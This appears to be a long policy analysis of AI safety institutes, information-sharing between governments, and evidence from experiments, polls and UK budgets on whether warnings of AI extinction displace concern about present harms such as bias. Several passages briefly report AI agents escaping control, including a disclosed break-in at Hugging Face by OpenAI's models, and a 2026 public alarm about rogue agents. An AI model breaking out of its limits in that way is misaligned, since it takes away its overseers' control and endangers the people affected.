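Allies also keep secrets from one another. Thurnherr sorted the information that the British and American institutes hold by how freely they should share it with other institutes.

| Share by default | Decide case by case | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons on how to run an institute | Early research results | Test results before a model's release |
| Standards for tests and risk management | Test results after a model's release | Access to unreleased models |
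| Testing software | Detailed test methods | Companies' trade secrets |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Forecasts of future capabilities | Detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

Her main reason for caution is that the institutes depend on companies' goodwill. A company whose secrets leak to a competitor may stop giving testers access, and an institute without legal powers can't force it to continue. Leaks could also help criminals, because testers who want to know whether a model can assist with a weapon have to get it to behave dangerously, and someone else could use the same technique to cause harm.

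These limits make it harder for other countries to learn from the leading one. A new institute receives the testing software and standards, but may not see the results that would convince its ministers the work is worth funding. If British testers found that an unreleased model could help design a pathogen, partners might hear of it only after the release, or never. A law that gave the institutes power to demand information would weaken the case for protecting companies' goodwill, as Thurnherr recognises, though it would not remove the danger of leaks.

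Britain's own access is not secure either, and a smaller country can count on even less. The minister who spoke to the Lords in June 2026 said the UK institute was one of a handful of organisations to have used Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable before their release. A peer responded that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to make both unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen.

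### Capacity and changes of government

The UK institute has priority access to publicly funded computing power worth more than £1.5 billion, which few governments could match. An institute with ten staff can run free British software on models that are already public, but would struggle to do large experiments. It would also be hiring from the same small pool of specialists as everyone else, so some of its hires would be people other institutes lose. Blomquist and colleagues add that poorer countries may think safety requirements would slow their development, as many of them thought limits on carbon emissions would.

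Governments that start a programme may not keep it going. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites President Biden's 2023 order, whose reporting rules for developers disappeared after a change of president. In Britain, Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the department that housed the AI Security Institute. According to Computer Weekly, Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes about twelve months, or three generations of frontier models, and asked for assurances that the institute would keep its momentum.

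This instability weakens the argument from the weakest-link case, which assumed that the leader could commit itself. Governments can't easily bind their successors. If a follower expects the next British government to cut spending from 60 to 20, it has no reason to spend more than 20 itself.

### Following in name only

Agreeing with a leading country is easier than working with it. Bucknall and colleagues call it "coordination" when countries endorse the same goals separately, and "collaboration" when they pursue them together. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement in Seoul in 2024 that reaffirmed their shared intentions on AI but did not commit them to joint work. The British and American institutes, by contrast, tested a model together.

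A government can found an AI safety institute as a symbolic gesture, much as it might sign a statement. It might rename an office that sets technical standards, send an official to international meetings and announce that it has joined the effort, without testing any models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* raises a worse possibility, that countries will sign safety agreements while continuing dangerous development through secret programmes or private companies.

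Following in name only does the most damage where protection depends on the smallest contribution. If a follower claims to spend 60 but spends 5, both countries get only the protection that 5 buys, and the leader may not find out until something goes wrong. The number of countries with an AI safety institute is therefore a poor measure of British influence. The tests that institute staff have run, and the cost of those tests, would be a better measure because they are much harder to fake.

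## Whether warnings of extinction lower public concern about present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested 10,800 people to see whether those who had just read a warning of extinction worried less about present harms, such as biased software or deepfakes, than those who hadn't.

### Three experiments with headlines

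The two political scientists ran their three experiments online in 2024, and nobody took part in more than one. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't change them to fit the results. Study 1, on 1 February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans.

In each study, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone.

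Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, the researchers asked how likely it was that AI would cause each outcome or be capable of causing it, which they call "capability". They later suspected that this question conflated two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, they asked all three questions.

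The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines on the average rating. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these values for the number of tests because they had registered 69 hypotheses. Without the adjustment, three or four would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance even if all 69 were false.

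| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (under 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
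| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The warnings did make people who read them think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven figures for present harms are positive, whereas distraction would have made them negative. Only the figure from Study 1 is clearly different from zero. In Study 3, participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal to them in impact.

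### The fall in Study 2

The exception is the rated impact of present harms in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, but the result is almost as strong as one at 0.049. Critics would also expect this fall, because a person who has just read about the end of humanity may find a biased hiring program less important by comparison.

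However, the same participants tended to rate present harms as more likely, though the evidence for this is weaker. Someone who would otherwise have rated both likelihood and impact at 7 would rate likelihood at 7.36 and impact at 6.58. The product of the two ratings, a crude measure of expected harm, would fall from 49 to 48.4.

Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a small rise instead of a fall. The unadjusted p-value for impact was 0.45, which implies a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the estimate) of about 0.15 and a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.18 to +0.40. The same calculation gives lower limits of about −0.11 for capability and −0.18 for likelihood on the ten-point scales. These results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than a fifth of a point, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

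Study 3 also recruited only Americans, whereas half the participants in Study 2 were British. If the warnings lowered concern only in Britain, Study 3 would not have detected it. That's a guess, but it would be easy to check, and the British government is the one critics most often accuse of being distracted.

The paper's title overstates its results. Hoes and Gilardi repeat the title's claim in their discussion, writing that reading about existential risks does not reduce concern about immediate harms. At the end of their results, they more carefully report no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction, which is a fairer description of the table. In a University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which is also about as much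 as the data support.

### What the experiments leave open

The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines. Someone who sees such headlines every week for two years might react differently, either because the effect builds up or because they stop noticing them. The participants were also paid volunteers from an online panel, balanced for gender and ideology but not drawn at random from the population.

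A bigger difficulty is that a comparison with people who read nothing doesn't test the critics' claim, which is that an article about extinction takes the place of one about discrimination. To test that, researchers would have to compare how much readers of each kind of article cared about discrimination afterwards, and find out how often newspapers really run the first kind in place of the second.

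The questionnaire may also have undone the effect it was meant to detect, because asking people to rate bias and misinformation reminds them that these problems exist. A person might rate bias as a serious problem when asked but never think about it otherwise. A stricter test would make participants choose, for example by having them divide 100 hours of parliamentary time among several AI risks or pick the next article to read.

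How worried people say they are is also a poor guide to what they want from politicians. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or a quarter of all respondents, left AI off their list. People could likewise stay worried about deepfakes while caring less whether anyone does something about them.

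Stated concern is still relevant to budgets. *Credible Threat*, a study of how people saw the coronavirus and climate change, found that those who perceived a greater threat from either were more willing to support government spending on research to reduce it. This held after allowing for political views and demographic differences. But survey respondents could support research on both dangers without giving anything up.

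The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that warnings of extinction don't distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open how the warnings affect institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

### Which messages people find compelling

In a test from October 2025, people did have to choose, but between messages rather than policies. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation, and the others work for a campaign agency and a think tank.

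The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw a given message about three times, alongside different messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything as very important.

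Messages about jobs scored highest. The three messages about children also did well, with similar scores. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The mental health theme would have scored higher without one message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

This counts against the expectation, drawn from the theory of competing social problems, that human extinction should easily attract attention because it is dramatic. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people may avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and did not test them on AI.

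Trippenbach and colleagues' data on Google searches are consistent with this. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement came out in May 2023, but stayed very low throughout, and the Bletchley summit barely affected them. News in August 2025 about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot produced a far larger rise in searches for AI and suicide, and searches for "AI regulation" rose too. Since few people looked up the extinction warning, it is unlikely to have displaced much else from public attention. But search data can't show what ministers and their advisers were reading, and Trippenbach and colleagues call search patterns volatile.

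The message test used only three messages, which can't represent everything a campaigner might say about extinction. Respondents said what they found compelling, but nobody recorded whether they then signed anything. The scores are relative, so ranking last doesn't mean that people were unconcerned. The test also didn't measure whether reading about extinction made anyone care less about jobs. It took place nine months before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which gave people a real example of AI agents escaping control.

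A longer and more personal appeal can change minds about extinction. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

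The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5 percent before the event to 56.9 percent afterwards. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Among the 15 who knew a little about the subject, 9 raised it and none lowered it. Among the 10 self-described experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it.

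The respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, about half of the 180 people in the audience are missing from the comparison, and no control group heard a different talk. Respondents' starting estimates were far above those of AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent. One of the paper's two authors was the speaker. Kestin and Soares also asked nothing about present harms, which is the main problem with using their results as evidence about crowding out. Agreement that extinction should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, but the statement put it "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, so people could agree without giving any other problem a lower priority. One extra question about discrimination or fraud, asked before and after the talk, would have made the event a small test of whether warnings of extinction reduce concern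 about present harms.

### The "finite pool of worry"

Well before the dispute over AI, psychologists had asked whether one fear displaces another. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources, so more worry about one threat leaves less for others. Much of the research is about climate change, and Covid-19 allowed a severe test of the hypothesis.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, early in the pandemic. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants considered it a bigger threat than Covid-19. Because the same people answered both surveys, a change in the sample can't explain the result. However, some other event between the surveys could have raised concern about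 the climate and hidden a fall caused by the pandemic.

Other researchers got different results. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites evidence that worry about climate change, online discussion of it and attention to news about it declined during the pandemic, and that this worry also falls during armed conflicts. It describes the evidence for a finite pool of worry as mixed.

Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. A person could have told a survey in June 2020 that climate change was a grave threat without having read an article about it since February. If concern about AI works the same way, Hoes and Gilardi's ratings would stay level even as people spent less time on present harms. However, a pandemic is far more likely to displace other worries than five headlines are. If Covid-19 had so little effect on the concern that Evensen and colleagues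 measured, a few articles about extinction probably have even less.

In the climate studies that found displacement, an immediate danger such as illness or war reduced concern about a more distant one. Critics of existential-risk talk fear the reverse, that a distant and speculative danger will displace concern about harms people already face. Applied to AI, the hypothesis would predict that losing a job or being defrauded makes people worry less about extinction, at least while extinction seems remote, and by the autumn of 2026 it seemed less remote to many people.

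### Polls before and after the alarm of September 2026

The alarm of September 2026 exposed the public to far more warnings than any experiment could. If those warnings had distracted people, concern about everyday harms should have dropped that autumn.

Quinnipiac University asked Americans the same question before and after weeks of news about rogue AI agents. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that in March 2026, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34 percent expected more good. At the end of September the figures were 53 and 34 percent, which *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) describes as little changed. In the September poll, 73 percent were also concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Even after the news about rogue agents, 52 percent were more worried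 about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more worried about autonomous agents doing so.

The question about daily life is broad, so a drop in concern about discrimination could have cancelled out a rise in concern about jobs. The Pew Research Center asked more specific questions in a mid-October survey of 5,273 Americans. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports sharp rises in the shares who expect AI to harm the environment and schools over the next 20 years. Some of that rise may have come before September, but it suggests that the public was still thinking about harms other than extinction.

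Earlier polls by YouGov show both kinds of concern growing at once. Between March and June 2025, the share of Americans who were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race rose from 37 to 43 percent (YouGov, 2025). The share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 percent, and worries about dependence on technology and the loss of face-to-face contact grew by five points each. Changes of this size are close to the polls' margin of error. Within each poll, the same people answered every question, so if the June sample happened to include more anxious people, all the figures would have risen together.

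Workers' fears for their own jobs hardly changed. In both July 2023 and June 2025, 35 percent were concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The figure was 36 percent in the spring of 2026, when the question in YouGov (2026) also covered salary cuts. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry did fall as concern about extinction grew, from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent in June 2025, but it was back up to 41 percent by the following spring. Distraction by warnings of extinction might explain the fall but not the recovery, while news about the labour market could explain both.

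The same people also tend to have both worries. A YouGov survey from early 2026, which asked about technology in general, found Democrats more concerned than Republicans that it would end humanity (46 to 37 percent) and about its effect on discrimination (70 to 44 percent). If each person had a fixed amount of worry about technology, Democrats' greater worry about extinction should have left them less worried about something else. They were less worried than Republicans about moral values, but more worried about the harms that critics of existential-risk talk care about most.

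YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. If worry about extinction crowds out concern about present harms, liberals' concern about bias and surveillance should have fallen relative to conservatives' over the same period. Pollsters who asked both groups about both subjects throughout those years could check this.

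None of these polls can isolate the effect of the warnings. Over the same period, AI became more capable, more people used it and companies announced layoffs, any of which could have raised concern about present harms and hidden a drop caused by talk of extinction. Roser also warns against polls whose respondents sign themselves up, as YouGov's do. One such poll found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, while a Pew survey with a random sample found 3 percent.

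Public concern is in any case an incomplete guide to which harms need attention, because people can't worry about harms they haven't noticed. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 960 Americans considered scenarios where a fictional chatbot went wrong. Most recognised failures they could see in its answers, such as invented facts, but they were often unaware of problems behind the answers, such as how developers collect and use data. People who are unaware of those problems can't become much less concerned about them, so steady poll results wouldn't prove that the problems were getting the attention they deserve.

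### Officials

Whether extinction warnings crowd out concern about present harms in government depends on what officials think, and officials have been studied much less than the public. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023 (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the surge of extinction warnings in 2023 began shortly before the second.

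Between the two surveys, the share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 percent. Across both surveys, officials mostly expected familiar harms, such as more surveillance (83 percent) and more misinformation (69 percent). Eighty percent favoured stricter data privacy rules, and 52 percent favoured auditing hiring software for bias.

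Greater pessimism about the distant future went together with more support for regulating AI, and many of the policies on the officials' list addressed present harms. This is evidence against the simple claim that warnings of extinction crowd out concern about present harms. But Hatz and colleagues did not ask whether the warnings had changed anyone's mind, and ChatGPT alone could explain the shift. Most of these officials also thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and about half felt too poorly informed to do so. They don't set research budgets or write the mandate of a safety institute. A minister who does has to make trade-offs that a survey respondent can avoid, and may choose different priorities.

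## Whether governments and funders that took up existential risk neglected present harms

What governments and foundations fund matters more here than opinions. Showing that a turn to existential risk crowded out work on present harms requires evidence that a government or foundation cut that work or refused to fund it after the turn, and that no other explanation fits the facts better. If a ministry closes an ethics unit to save money, the unit's work suffers, but not because of fear of extinction. Crowding out is hardest to detect when work on present harms grew, but more slowly than it would have otherwise, because funders do not announce the grants they decide not to make.

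### The first attempt to check

In 2023 the researcher Erich Grunewald, whose data Swoboda and colleagues later used, looked for evidence that existential risk had drawn attention or money away from present harms. He examined new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of people who campaign on present harms, grants to their organisations, and the history of environmentalism. He thought each kind of evidence was weak by itself, but that together they gave some reason to believe neither attention nor money had been diverted so far. Grunewald works in AI governance and disclosed that he was closer to people who worry about extinction than to their critics.

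The Bletchley summit was the best evidence Grunewald found for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers had said beforehand that they thought existing international processes and each country's own institutions would deal better with misinformation, bias and mass automation, and that they did not mean to play these problems down. Grunewald found this reasonable, just as a summit on the environment might discuss climate change and leave litter to local councils. He gave more weight to Biden's executive order, which came out just before the summit and covered present harms too.

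The organisers' argument only works if the domestic institutions exist and can do the job. In Britain's case that is open to doubt.

Grunewald built a simple causal model of Google searches. He assumed that general interest in AI drives both searches about existential risk and searches about topics such as algorithmic bias, and that no unmeasured influence drives both. He then controlled for general interest and treated any remaining link as the effect of searches about existential risk. He estimated this effect for 14 search terms, including harms, campaigners and organisations.

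Ten of the 14 estimates had 95 percent confidence intervals that included zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the linguist Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for AI ethics fell by 0.1. Grunewald named copyright as the one possible exception to his conclusion, but his interval for AI ethics, from −0.24 to −0.02, is also entirely below zero.

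He admitted that the model's main assumption was false. Bender had publicly attacked the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so someone who read about extinction might look her up without becoming more concerned about the harms she studies. If a lawsuit over training data came in a week when extinction was out of the news, existential risk would seem to suppress interest in copyright. The follower counts are also hard to interpret. Bender, Whittaker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gained followers faster around the time of the warnings, perhaps because they were well-known critics of the warnings.

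The comparison with environmentalism was also largely inconclusive. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and someone could complain that climate change has distracted governments from it. People in richer countries breathe cleaner air than they did a decade ago, but Grunewald pointed out that this could have happened even if climate change had been a distraction.

His evidence stopped within months of the first warnings. Governments plan spending over several years, so Britain's record since then is a better test.

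### Britain's data ethics centre

When Britain set up its £100 million taskforce, it already had a government body for present harms. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, founded in 2018, worked on the algorithms that companies and public bodies were using. Its chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that it had £2.5 million for its first 12 months, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The taskforce received forty times that amount.

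On 9 September 2023, less than two months before Bletchley, the government closed the centre's advisory board of independent experts without a public announcement. The board had last met four days earlier, according to minutes from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023). The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* quoted the board's interim chair, Neil Lawrence, as having "strong suspicions" about the closure, which he said nobody had discussed with him. Critics told the outlet that Sunak cared more about entrepreneurs' existential fears than about software already in use in Britain, such as programs that predict welfare fraud.

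The timing fits the crowding-out argument, but a minister gave Parliament a more routine explanation in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (Camrose, 2023): the members' fixed terms ended that month, and the centre would consult a broader pool of experts.

A former senior official at the centre told The Record that ministers had lost interest in it well before that. By then the centre had served under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. Officials had expected it to become independent, perhaps with a basis in law, but the government absorbed it into the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Central government had also made little use of the centre's standard for disclosing which algorithms public bodies use. This neglect began before ministers took any interest in existential risk, so existential risk can't explain it.

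The centre didn't shrink in 2023 either. It had the equivalent of 29.9 full-time staff at the end of the 2022–23 financial year, according to *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, an answer from the minister Murray (2025). It had about 32.9 a year later, according to another of Murray's answers. The extinction statement, the taskforce's first work and the summit all came during those twelve months. The centre also changed departments in that time, so the two figures may not be exactly comparable.

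Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the centre also began the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition in which the UK government offered companies up to £400,000 to tackle bias and discrimination in AI systems. This was new funding for a present harm when the initial alarm about existential risk was at its height, though the amount was very small.

The centre disappeared in stages after that. In February 2024 it became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a name that DSIT's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* linked to innovation and economic growth. Murray said the new name did not change its remit. In January 2025 the Labour government, elected the previous July, broke the unit up. Murray (2025), in *Innovation*, listed where the pieces went:

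| Work | New home |
|---|---|
| Responsible use of AI and data by public bodies, algorithmic transparency, privacy technology | Government Digital Service |
| AI assurance (ways of checking whether AI systems are trustworthy) and a prize for AI innovation | AI Opportunities Unit |
| Research on public attitudes | Digital inclusion team |

The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) presented this as integration. But when an MP asked how many staff now did equivalent work, Murray gave no number and said the unit's functions had no direct equivalent in the Government Digital Service. Because the department does not count this work, outsiders will find it hard to notice if it is cut.

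The break-up made work on present harms less visible. It followed Britain's turn to existential risk, but it came fourteen months after the Bletchley summit, under a different government that wanted people to adopt AI faster. That priority also explains why AI assurance went to a unit for AI opportunities.

### How bias left the institute's remit

The critics have a better case on the UK institute's remit. When Sunak launched the institute, he said it would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. When Kyle renamed it in February 2025, the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, insisted that its focus had been on security from the start (Fortune, 2025), but that is hard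 to reconcile with what Sunak had promised.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned". He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had committed to tackle.

So the government narrowed its work on a present harm after taking up existential risk, but there is much less evidence that taking up existential risk led it to do so. Kyle announced the change at a security conference, where he said that Britain rejects "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised growth and jobs (Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). The official announcement, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, was about national security and crime, and included an agreement with Anthropic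 to help the economy grow. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the change as a turn towards defence and national security.

In a statement to Parliament, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, Kyle cited Bengio's report and said that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, so he did not dismiss the larger danger.

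The AI Security Institute's choice of which present harms to keep studying is better evidence than the speeches. Its *Our Research Agenda* includes crime, manipulation of users, overreliance on AI and labour market changes that threaten the economy. It began researching overreliance and jobs in 2025, the same year it dropped bias. If fear of extinction had led the institute to drop bias, the same fear should have led it to drop fraud and overreliance too. A turn to security explains why it kept crime and dropped bias, which is a matter of equality law, but it doesn't explain the work on jobs.

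Critics could still make a narrower argument. Research on AI systems that escape control survived the change because ministers could present it as a matter of security. Research on bias may have had few defenders in an institute that grew out of a taskforce on frontier models, making it easy to remove when ministers wanted a sharper focus. To test this, researchers would need to know how many of the institute's staff had worked on bias before 2025.

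### What happened to bias elsewhere in government

In a letter to a Commons committee, Kyle said his department was addressing bias in other ways, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance. The challenge ended in March 2025, weeks after the letter, having paid just over £465,000 to four projects, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). That equals about two and a half days of the institute's budget for 2025/26. A month before the letter, the government had broken up the unit responsible for AI assurance and moved the work to the AI Opportunities Unit.

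The four projects produced a good deal of knowledge for the money. One team asked language models to rank job applicants with almost identical CVs, under names that suggested different ethnic groups and sexes. It repeated each ranking 200 times for each of four jobs. The models showed racial and gender bias, but its direction depended on the job. One model tended to favour women for a post in human resources and men for a post in software engineering. An employer who tested a model on a single vacancy could therefore miss the bias or get its direction wrong.

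A team at King's College London studied a model that hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrests. The team analysed more than 10,000 patient records and found that the model did worse for people with short medical histories, including younger patients with fewer other illnesses. The hospital data was also biased because doctors identify cardiac arrest differently in women and men. The team changed the model's design and added clinical guidelines, and clinicians then agreed with its output about 90 percent of the time.

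The hospital project needed patient records and clinicians, which supports the summit organisers' view that other bodies can handle such problems better than an institute for frontier AI. But a £465,000 scheme was a very small replacement for a promise to study bias at national level.

The fairness scheme wasn't the only public money for such research. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the largest public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* lists responsible and trustworthy AI as one of six priorities but gives no separate figure for it. Even 2 percent of the total would be £8 million a year, many times what the fairness scheme cost. Counting only schemes with "fairness" in the name may therefore miss most of the research.

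### Where the institute's money came from

Two years after Bletchley, DSIT (2025) published plans to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The department said this was enough to maintain current operations, but it is a 9 percent cut even before inflation. The £240 million for the four later years is about 0.4 percent of DSIT's £58.5 billion research budget, which also pays for the Met Office and the UK Space Agency. Without the institute, the £60 million a year could as easily have gone to a weather supercomputer as to research on discrimination.

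People harmed by a biased program usually need someone to enforce the law more than they need research. In Britain much of that work falls to the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told MPs and peers in February 2026 that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she called a cut of 35 percent over ten years (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026)). She expected a small rise the following year. The commission has to cover every kind of discrimination and human rights problem with little more than a quarter of the AI Security Institute's funding. Stephenson said it would like to do a great deal more on AI if it had the money.

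The freeze started eleven years before the Bletchley summit, so concern about existential risk did not cause it. Nor did that concern cause the delay in regulating facial recognition. Police first used it on live video in 2016, Stephenson said, and the government was only now looking into regulation. She also cited the tax authority's attempt to find people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63 percent of those cases, the claimants had not permanently left. Some may have flown out and come home over the Irish land border, where the travel data did not record them.

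Other regulators had more staff or stronger powers. A director of Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it had about 60 experts in AI and machine learning. The data protection regulator was gaining powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses. If concern about extinction were holding back work on present harms in general, these regulators should have been affected too. The differences between regulators have more to do with each one's own budget and the law it works under.

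### The package of October 2026

By early 2026 ministers were talking more about present harms. In February, after a summit in India, Narayan told the same committee that the debate had moved from "very long-term questions" at Bletchley to issues in people's daily lives, such as child safety and violence against women and girls. He called the Bletchley discussions insular and elite, and contrasted the roughly 250 participants there with 250,000 in India (Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026)). He also said the government was seeking powers to bring more AI chatbots under online safety law.

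The summer's incidents could have reversed this. In October the chancellor, John Healey, announced a large package before his first Budget, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the main amounts.

| Purpose | Money |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including a £100 million AI laboratory | £165 million |
| More for the AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| A centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in computer systems | £70 million |
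| Cyber defence with AI agents | £60 million |
| More for a fund that invests in British AI companies | £60 million |
| Research on how AI will change jobs and industry | £10 million a year |

The first four items add up to £415 million. In *Budget 2026*, Koopman (2026) put the whole package for AI safety and British technology companies at more than £700 million.

The extra £120 million increases the institute's planned budget for the four years to 2029/30 by half. If ministers spread it evenly over the last three of those years, the annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

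The second alarm did not stop the government's work on AI and jobs. In March the previous chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had announced an institute to monitor AI's effects on productivity and jobs, according to AJ Bell's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute*. Ministers later announced £10 million a year for jobs, when fear of rogue AI was at its highest. A critic could see crowding out in the gap between that sum and the £415 million for security, but the money for jobs is also new.

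Most of the £415 million is for cyber defence and biosecurity, which neither side of the debate has much reason to oppose. The only money for research on loss of control is part of the institute's share, so the total is not a measure of spending on existential risk.

The four security items don't include discrimination. Healey said he shared working people's concerns about AI, and far more voters fear for their jobs than know that a program has unfairly rejected them. Present harms therefore also compete with one another for attention, and those that victims can't see are at a disadvantage even when nobody is discussing extinction.

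The institute has gained a better position in government as well as more money. In July 2026 the new government abolished DSIT, and Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reports that Narayan moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across departments. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office. Digital inclusion, which took over the ethics centre's research on public attitudes, went to the culture department. This leaves the people who test frontier models closer to the prime minister than some of those who worked on everyday uses of AI. But the reorganisation was not a response to the summer's alarm, since Narayan left DSIT on 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

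### The United States

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which had set American policy on both kinds of risk. That March, the government's standards agency gave new instructions to outside researchers who worked with the American institute. The instructions dropped earlier references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and asked for work to reduce "ideological bias".

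In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the agency to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risks. The administration kept tests of frontier models for dangers to national security. Britain also kept security work and dropped fairness work, but the American motive is much clearer. Trump and his officials opposed fairness work on political grounds, and they were not especially fond of warnings about extinction either.

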